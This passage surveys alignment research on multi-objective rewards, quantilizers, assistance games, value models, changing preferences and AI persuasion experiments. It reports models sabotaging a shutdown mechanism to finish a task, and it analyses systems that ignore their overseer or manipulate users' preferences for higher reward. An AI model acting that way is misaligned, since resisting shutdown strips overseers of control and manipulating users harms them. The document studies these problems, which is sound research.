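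| True utility | Maximising the sum gives (10, 0) | Maximising the logarithms gives (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* (weights correct) | 6 | 5.2 |
| 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* (weights reversed) | 4 | 4.8 |

Using the logarithms loses 13% of the value if the designer was right, but reduces the loss if she was wrong.

Neither formula protects a value that the designer left out. If the librarian also repairs damaged books and neither formula includes repairs, maximising either one leaves no time for them. Diminishing returns affect only the balance between the values the formula includes.

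### Soft maximin

A more cautious rule, maximin, scores each action by its worst result on any objective. A tiny harm to one value can therefore rule out an action that would hugely benefit another. "Soft" versions fall between maximin and an ordinary average. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes one with an adjustable number, α, which is close to maximin when α is large and close to the average when α is small.

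Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, designed another version, called SFELLA. It converts an action's score *x* on each objective into ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is positive and 1 − e^(−*x*) if it is not, then adds up the results. Large losses quickly become almost impossible to make up for:

| Loss on one objective | Gain on another that makes up for it |
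|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA on four small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent received one reward for doing the task and a separate penalty for side effects, such as leaving a bottle on the floor. The researchers judged it by a third score that it never saw. They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold method, which first keeps side effects within a set limit and only then tries to do the task well. After training, the average scores were:

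| Puzzle | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry bottles that break if dropped | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Carry bottles that don't break | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Go through doors and close them | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Push a box out of the way | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method on the first three puzzles. The threshold agent sometimes picked up two bottles and then stopped making progress, because any step might make it drop one.

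SFELLA did badly on the last puzzle. The agent can quickly push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take longer and push it aside. The quick route scores −4 and the slow one 40. SFELLA averaged 4.4, so it probably chose the slow route only about a fifth of the time. When the researchers multiplied the penalty for moving the box by ten, SFELLA scored 40. When they divided the penalty for dropping breakable bottles by 100, its score on the bottle puzzle fell from 36 to 7, well below the plain sum's 26. A designer who uses SFELLA must therefore still choose the size of each penalty, which is much like choosing weights.

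In another test, the agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an older formula that caps the value of any gain. When a visit to the gold yielded 16 times as much as a visit to the food, the agent spent about 5% of its time at the gold with SFELLA and less than 1% with the older formula. With SFELLA, it ended up with far more gold and only slightly less food and drink.

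These tests involved two or three objectives. With dozens, almost every action would harm at least one, and a cautious system might do nothing. Smith and colleagues suggested the system should ask a person for help if it rejects an action that a plain sum of the objectives would have chosen and has no usable alternative. They also hoped that using several measures would weaken Goodhart's law, since the system would not be optimising any one measure alone, but they did not test this. In a post about the project, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert called themselves "moderately convinced" that researchers should explore systems with several objectives.

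### Aiming for a target

People want some things only up to a point, such as heat in a room. An objective can allow for this by penalising distance from a target in either direction.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to maximising a single reward, which measures how much closer each step brings the system to its target. The proof requires later rewards to count for slightly less than earlier ones. Suppose a room is 4 degrees too cold and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. Warming the room by 4 degrees at once earns 4. Warming it by 2 degrees in each of two steps earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. The system therefore does best by reaching the target quickly, and it loses reward if it overshoots.

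A target temperature removes the reason to heat the room to 40 degrees, but doesn't limit the electricity bill. If the thermometer is unreliable, a system that is 99.9% sure the room is at the right temperature could still use enormous resources to become 99.99% sure.

A well-designed objective does not guarantee good behaviour. The scoring in *BioBlue* included targets and diminishing returns, but the language models still pushed one quantity far too high or neglected another. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposed benchmarks that test AI agents on such problems, including some in which several agents share resources.

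### One reward or several?

In 2021 David Silver and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that tries to avoid hunger, for example, needs to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that animals have several drives, and that a powerful AI system with a single reward could be dangerous even if that reward were enough to produce intelligence. They recommended giving the system a separate reward for each value.

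Some objections to a single reward apply only to weighted sums. Suppose a system must choose among three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two plans always has a weighted total of at least 5, while the third has 4, so no weighted sum ranks the balanced plan first. A sum of logarithms also gives each plan a single number, but it does rank the balanced plan first.

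Rewards that score each step separately are harder to defend. Suppose a robot can feed either a cat or a dog each day, and we want to maximise the number of meals received by whichever animal gets fewer. If feeding one animal earns more reward, the robot will feed only that animal. If both earn the same, feeding only one is as good as alternating, so no fixed pair of rewards makes alternating the best choice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that rewards of this type cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

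A single reward would work if the robot counted the meals and the reward could depend on the count. In the tests with food and drink, Smith and colleagues' agents kept a running total for each objective.

The best case for separate rewards is therefore practical. A hospital could see that its scheduling system had reduced waiting times by giving nurses less rest, and then change the priorities. If the system had already learned good schedules for several sets of priorities, the hospital would not need to retrain it. But each time the system produces a schedule, it still needs a rule for how much rest to give up for shorter waits.

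### Absolute priorities for AI

Benavoli and colleagues want AI systems to give some instructions absolute priority, as the car buyer did with safety. Their main example is an order to shut down. Suppose a system's utility is the value of its task plus a fixed value for being on or off. The system then has a reason to resist the order if it prefers to be on, or to provoke one if it prefers to be off. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the value of shutting down depend on whether a person has asked for it.

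Even then, a finite penalty might not be enough. If the penalty for disobeying is 100 units of utility and finishing the task is worth 101, the system will disobey. If obedience had absolute priority, no task could outweigh the order.

Their case for this design is theoretical, and they acknowledge that a system would find it hard to learn such a priority from examples of people's preferences. The design would also have the same problem as the woman who would not cross the street for $10 million. If the system gave absolute priority to minimising the chance of disobedience, it might do nothing but check that its off switch worked.

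Language models have not treated shutdown orders as an absolute priority. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation, even though developers usually intend instructions there to override the user's.

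### Choosing a good option instead of the best

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks a good option at random instead of the best one. Suppose a program generates 1,000 plans like those a human manager would write and ranks them by a proxy. A maximiser would choose the top plan, while a 1% quantilizer would choose at random from the top ten. More generally, a quantilizer starts with a set of options and their usual probabilities, called the base distribution. It keeps the highest-ranked options that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, then picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities.

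No option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The average harm therefore cannot exceed 1/*q* times the average harm from following the base distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 of the manager's plans would be disastrous, and the proxy scores follow a bell curve:

| The program chooses from | Average proxy score (standard deviations above the manager's average) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
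|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 0.01% |
| The top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| The top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| The top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |

The guarantee covers every kind of harm, including harm to attributes that nobody has measured, so the quantilizer protects omitted attributes better than logarithms or targets do. But this protection depends on the quality of the base distribution. If managers routinely neglect their staff's health, the quantilizer may choose plans that do the same. It will also almost never find a brilliant plan that no manager would have thought of.

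The guarantee weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. If it chooses each of three steps from the top 10%, a dangerous combination of steps can become 1,000 times as likely. To keep the original guarantee, it would have to choose a plan for all three steps at once.

In 2019 Ryan Carey tested quantilizers on simple simulated tasks with flawed scores. Best-of-*n* sampling, which Gao and colleagues used on language models, offers similar protection, because no reply can become more than *n* times as likely as it is in a single sample. Their gold score still fell when *n* was large enough, so limiting harm in this way does not ensure that further optimisation will help.

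### Stopping early or changing the proxy

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop pursuing a proxy when true utility starts to fall. Gao and colleagues could see when this happened because they had a gold model to stand in for true utility. In 2024 Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time without observing the true reward, but a designer can use it only if she knows how far the proxy might differ from that reward.

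Neth considers a less demanding version, in which people notice whether things are getting better or worse without knowing by how much. When things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. This does not guarantee the best state, and true utility may fall from the beginning, but it can prevent a long decline.

Neth points out that it can be hard to judge even whether things are getting better or worse. The harm may appear only later, as when a chatbot gives flattering but bad advice. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, which could lead people to abandon a useful proxy. A failing proxy may also be hard to abandon, because an institution may have legal reasons to keep using it or an AI system might resist being switched off.

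Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a designer can reach the best state if she keeps revising the proxy. At each stage, she includes the attribute on which extra resources would do the most good and the one on which they would do the least, and holds the others constant. Suppose the website starts with revenue and quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. If the software maximises revenue plus diversity, the total rises to 19.0. If it then maximises quality plus well-being, the total reaches 19.9, and a few more changes of proxy bring it to 20.

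Neth objects that the designer used a proxy because she couldn't measure well-being. To revise the proxy this way, she would have to measure every attribute, know how much each contributes to true utility, and hold constant the ones she had left out. If she could do all that, she would hardly need a proxy. Trying to do well on several proxies at once is easier, but they may all omit the same thing.

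Measuring more can still be worth the cost, which Neth compares with the loss from using a proxy. When the website maximises revenue plus quality, that loss is 5.9 units, so the designer should find and maximise true utility if doing so costs less than that.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

In an assistance game, an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and learns about them from what she does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues introduced this approach in 2016. The following year they used it to study when a system would let a person switch it off.

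Suppose an AI system works for an online shop and is considering a refund. The shop's manager would value the refund at either 10 or −10, depending on facts that she knows and the system doesn't. The system can pay the refund, do nothing (which is worth 0) or let her decide:

| Chance that the refund is good | Pay at once | Let her decide, if she is always right | Let her decide, if she is wrong 10% of the time |
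|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

When an AI system is unsure what a person wants, letting her decide is best even if she sometimes makes mistakes. When the system is 95% sure it is right, her decision is worth having only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. A system that is overconfident or underestimates her judgement will therefore ignore her.

Benavoli and colleagues proved that the system always has reason to accept a perfectly rational person's supervision. If she makes mistakes, it will accept her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about her utility function. A reward model that gives each reply a single score, with no margin of error, doesn't track this uncertainty.

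A manager who is forced to choose between options she cannot compare can look irrational. An AI system that assumes her preferences are complete may then defer to her less, so Benavoli and colleagues want the system to allow for incomplete preferences.

The system also needs an accurate model of how people make mistakes. A designer could list the known biases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that she might miss important ones. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have programs learn people's biases along with their preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that programs cannot distinguish the two from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would explain why someone takes the first acceptable job because looking further is tiring. It explains less well why someone goes into a donut shop against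 her own plans.

Uncertainty also doesn't help if the manager's true objective isn't among those the system considers. Suppose she cares about the shop's costs, its returns policy and not humiliating honest customers, but the system considers only costs and policy. As it sees more of her decisions, it may become more confident in a wrong explanation of them and consult her less often. Customers' dignity is then an omitted attribute, as it would be in an ordinary proxy.

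Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. It reduced the number of actions people had to take. A half-built house reveals much more about its builder's goal than most behaviour does, so the result doesn't show that the method would help someone with a career or a friendship.

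### Norms and roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A good tutor, for example, doesn't always give pupils the answers they want. A narrow tool would follow the standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Different systems could then serve different purposes without anyone having to combine all of humanity's preferences into one function.

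Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample probably favoured methods based on preferences, because the researchers searched for papers that cited four influential works, mostly about training AI systems on human feedback.

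A ranking of options also leaves out a person's reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of someone who puts her career before her relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and distinguish her values from addictions and passing fads. If she asked an assistant for help with her health, for example, it might find out that she cared more about energy and joy than about living as long as possible.

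Such a model needs a standard for what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues reply that preference-based methods need one too. Economists who disregard choices driven by addiction, for instance, have already judged that those choices don't reflect what matters to the person. Edelman and colleagues prefer to state such judgements openly. They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

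Companies already use written principles, such as the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Edelman and colleagues think plain text gives a system too little guidance on applying a principle in a new situation. A sentence such as "respect the user's autonomy" does not settle whether an assistant should help someone gamble.

Another question is who should write the standards. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study in which Stevie Bergman and colleagues asked members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules AI should follow. The rules they gave differed from those of AI developers. But Li warns that such consultation burdens the communities involved and may work best for those that already have the institutions to organise it.

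Standards still require trade-offs. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis, although both accept the same ethical principles, including respecting patients' choices and doing them good. These principles conflict when a patient refuses a treatment that would help him. A rule can settle some cases in advance, for example by forbidding the hospital's AI system to treat a competent adult without consent, but it cannot settle how hard the system should try to persuade him. The hospital must decide how much pressure on a patient is acceptable for a given improvement in his chances of recovery, which is a trade-off rate between autonomy and health.

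## Which preferences should an AI serve when a person's preferences change?

Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. If it refuses, it disobeys her current request, but if it orders the burger, it ignores the instruction she gave for this situation.

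*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a harder problem. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat vegetables. She would end up eating badly but content. The Alice who first instructed it would be horrified, but the final Alice would approve. An AI system may score better by changing the person it serves, whereas nobody set out to change Parfit's nobleman.

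### A reward function that can change

Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. They write *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to an action *a* that takes the world from *s* to *s*′. Each action can change θ as well as the world. A person in one state can also score what happens to her in another, so Alice can say today how she wants the assistant to treat her when she is craving a burger.

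The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He originally assigns −100 to each step on which the system shows him conspiracy content and 10 to each step on which it doesn't. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then assigns 100 to each further exposure. If the system stops, he returns to his original views.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step, as judged by the preferences he has at that step:

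| Number of steps | Never show him conspiracies | Always show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by converting him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If a person's average satisfaction could be higher after the switch than it could ever be before, maximising moment-by-moment satisfaction over a long enough period will favour the switch.

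The argument that the system should convert Bob if he would be much happier relies on adding together the scores of two different Bobs. This makes sense only if a point means the same to both, and Pettigrew's weighted total of selves faces the same difficulty. Either Bob could also exaggerate his scores to get his way.

Looking only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it causes problems in another of the paper's examples, where a user enjoys clickbait at first and then becomes disillusioned with everything the site recommends. A system that considers only the next step will choose clickbait. One that plans further ahead will avoid it until the last step, when there are no later recommendations for it to affect. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

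### Locking preferences in

An alternative is to learn what Bob wants at the start and ignore any later changes, so that the system gains nothing by converting him. This works if he still has his original views at that point. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he recovers his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not help, because he will ask for more of the same as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist.

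Lock-in can happen even when a person's beliefs are ordinary. A therapy chatbot might learn a client's preferences in the first week, when he still approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. It would then encourage those habits, although he might otherwise have come to question them.

Serving a person's original preferences can also turn him into someone who hates the result. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he will become one and dislike it, scoring each step of his new life at −10. An assistant that goes only by his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway.

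### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could have when a person's preferences may change:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What it permits | What it forbids | Does it convert Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changing her if later satisfaction makes up for the cost | Changes that cost more satisfaction than they bring | Yes |
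| Final reward | Hers at the end | Any change that leaves her approving of what happened | Only what her final self dislikes | Yes |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Overriding what she comes to want later | Serving new preferences that conflict with the old | No, but it keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | Influence that those preferences favour | Serving conflicting tastes that the AI created | No |
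| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Anything that lets her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | All influence on her preferences, good or bad | No |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the next step only | Whatever pleases her now | Accepting a cost now for a later benefit | No, but it keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever that set favours | Serving preferences that conflict with it | Depends on the designer's choice |
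| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Plans that all of them rate at least as highly as the AI doing nothing | Plans that any of them rates below doing nothing | No |

If several plans pass ParetoUD's test, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

Every objective fails in some cases. An AI maximising real-time or final reward converts Bob. The usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. An AI maximising initial, natural shifts or myopic reward pushes Derek into poetry. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right preferences, but she has to know which ones are right.

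Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these mistakes mostly by having the AI do nothing. In the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list solutions, constrained real-time reward always leaves things as they would have been by default, and ParetoUD does so in four.

The fifth example shows that even ParetoUD can permit questionable influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because every version of Charlie thinks two units are better than one. Yet his own score for his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. ParetoUD takes into account how much each version of Charlie thinks he should drink, but not what it is like for him to become more anxious.

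One function can still account for all these changes. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a designer can score every possible history of a person's states and the AI's actions, she can rewrite her objective as a fixed reward function that depends on the whole history. But this works for real-time, final and initial reward alike, so it doesn't help her choose between them.

The numbers may not even contain enough information to make the choice. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it does, she will exercise, feel energetic and want more nudges, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her example exactly the same states, actions and scores as Bob's. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, but an objective that sees only the numbers must treat them alike. (Others would leave Diana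 alone too, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.)

### Do AI systems change what people think or want?

The example of Bob assumes that an AI system can change him in one step. Experiments have tested how much real systems can influence people.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

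*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

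One possible reason is that people tend to adopt opinions they have written down. Another may be that, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes, people with an AI assistant start judging and elaborating on the ideas it offers instead of searching their memories for ideas.

Conversation can also have a large effect, at least at first. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first experiment, leading competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters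 did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

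In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than those who had an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers raised donations by only about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically indistinguishable-from-zero 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

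The experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | Opinions on social and political issues | In the writing and in a survey afterwards |
| Conversations about policy | Agreement with a policy | Straight afterwards and 5 to 10 months later |
| Conversations about charity | A choice with real money | Straight afterwards and about 4.5 months later |

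None of them measured lasting values, such as how much people care about security or about helping others. A change of opinion may come from new beliefs alone, as when someone stops supporting the death penalty because they no longer think it deters murder. The link between factual claims and persuasion suggests that many participants changed their beliefs, though the experiments can't distinguish this from a change of values. To find out whether AI changes values, researchers could give people a values questionnaire before they start using an assistant and again after a year, and compare them with people randomly assigned not to use one.

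The experiments also don't directly test Carroll and colleagues' main worry, that training a system to satisfy people will teach it to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade, and the writing assistants were biased by design, so the results show only that AI systems can influence people. On the other hand, conversations with a median length of 14 minutes may be a poor guide to the effects of an assistant that someone uses every day for years.

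### Judging how a preference changes

If Bob and Diana have the same numbers, the difference between them may lie in how their preferences change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that an AI system should improve a person's well-being only within limits on how it changes her. They want it to avoid creating conflict between her wishes and her deeper values or making her beliefs less accurate, to do things she will endorse on reflection, to limit its total influence, and to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. They offer this untested proposal as a starting point and leave open how to measure these things and where to set the limits.

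Alice's case shows how such standards might work. Her assistant could refuse the burger, order it, or gradually persuade her to stop worrying about her health:

| Standard | Refuse | Order | Persuade her not to worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| She consented in advance | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| She endorses it at the end | Depends on how she feels later | Depends on how she feels later | Passes if she ends up content |
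| She can reverse it | Passes | Passes for one meal | Fails if she no longer wants to |

**Consent in advance** gives the clearest answer. Alice foresaw that she would ask for fast food and said what to do about it, and she never agreed to let the assistant play on her worries. But she couldn't foresee everything. If her doctor has since told her she can eat what she likes, refusing her no longer serves any purpose. The assistant could have asked at the start how she wanted to be able to cancel the instruction, for example by giving a day's notice, since a craving will often pass in that time and a real change of mind probably won't.

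**Endorsement on reflection** depends on when Alice reflects. Kanwal and Tran measure her dissatisfaction by the preferences she has at the end of the period, so if she has stopped worrying by then, she would pass the test. Final reward has the same flaw. They mention asking for her endorsement over a longer window instead, but that helps only if she still objects at some point in that window. It would be better to tell her how her preferences changed before asking whether she approves, which is close to Christman's test of whether a desire is a person's own. She might be angry to learn that the assistant had played down the risks because contented users give higher ratings.

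The requirement not to make Alice's beliefs less accurate rules out some of what endorsement misses. It applies to what she believes as well as what the assistant tells her, so true but one-sided remarks would fail if they left her with a false picture of her diet. Calming fears that were already exaggerated would pass, and might do her good.

Avoiding inner conflict is a less helpful guide to which preferences an AI should serve. The assistant could resolve the conflict between Alice's wish for burgers and her concern for her health by weakening either one. Kanwal and Tran want a person's everyday choices to fit her deeper commitments, but their formula measures only how much the two disagree. Alice would therefore score well if she stopped caring about her health.

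A limit on total influence needs a baseline, which is a prediction of how Alice's preferences would have developed without the assistant. If she would have gone on eating fast food, then teaching her to enjoy vegetables counts towards the limit, even though she asked for it. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, and that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for problems such as addiction. Their formula adds up the distance from the baseline at every step. With a limit of 6, the assistant could shift Alice's preferences by 3 points for two months, but a lasting shift of 1 point would exceed the limit in the seventh month. The formula therefore penalises lasting changes, including the healthy habits Alice wanted.

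**Reversibility** is closest to Kanwal and Tran's idea of keeping options open. By this standard, the assistant can safely refuse to order Alice a burger, because she can walk to the shop, or order one, because a single meal does little harm. The effects of a hundred burgers are harder to undo. Persuading her not to worry is the most dangerous option, even if she could restore her old settings at any time, because she might no longer want to. Bob could also ask to stop seeing conspiracies, but he won't, because he is a conspiracy theorist. An assistant would therefore have to check with Alice early and often, while she still remembers why she gave the first instruction.

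Together, the standards of consent in advance, accurate beliefs and reversibility give good reasons to stop the assistant from talking Alice out of her worries to make her easier to please. They don't settle what it should do if she changed her mind without its help. Consent favours following the instruction she gave before she changed her mind, while reversibility allows the assistant to follow either her old preferences or her new ones.

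Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about such cases, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. A friend who had promised to keep Alice away from burgers would probably ask what had changed. If Alice said she was tired and it was Friday, the friend might remind her of the promise. If she said she had thought about it for weeks and would rather enjoy her food than live a little longer, a good friend would probably let her order.
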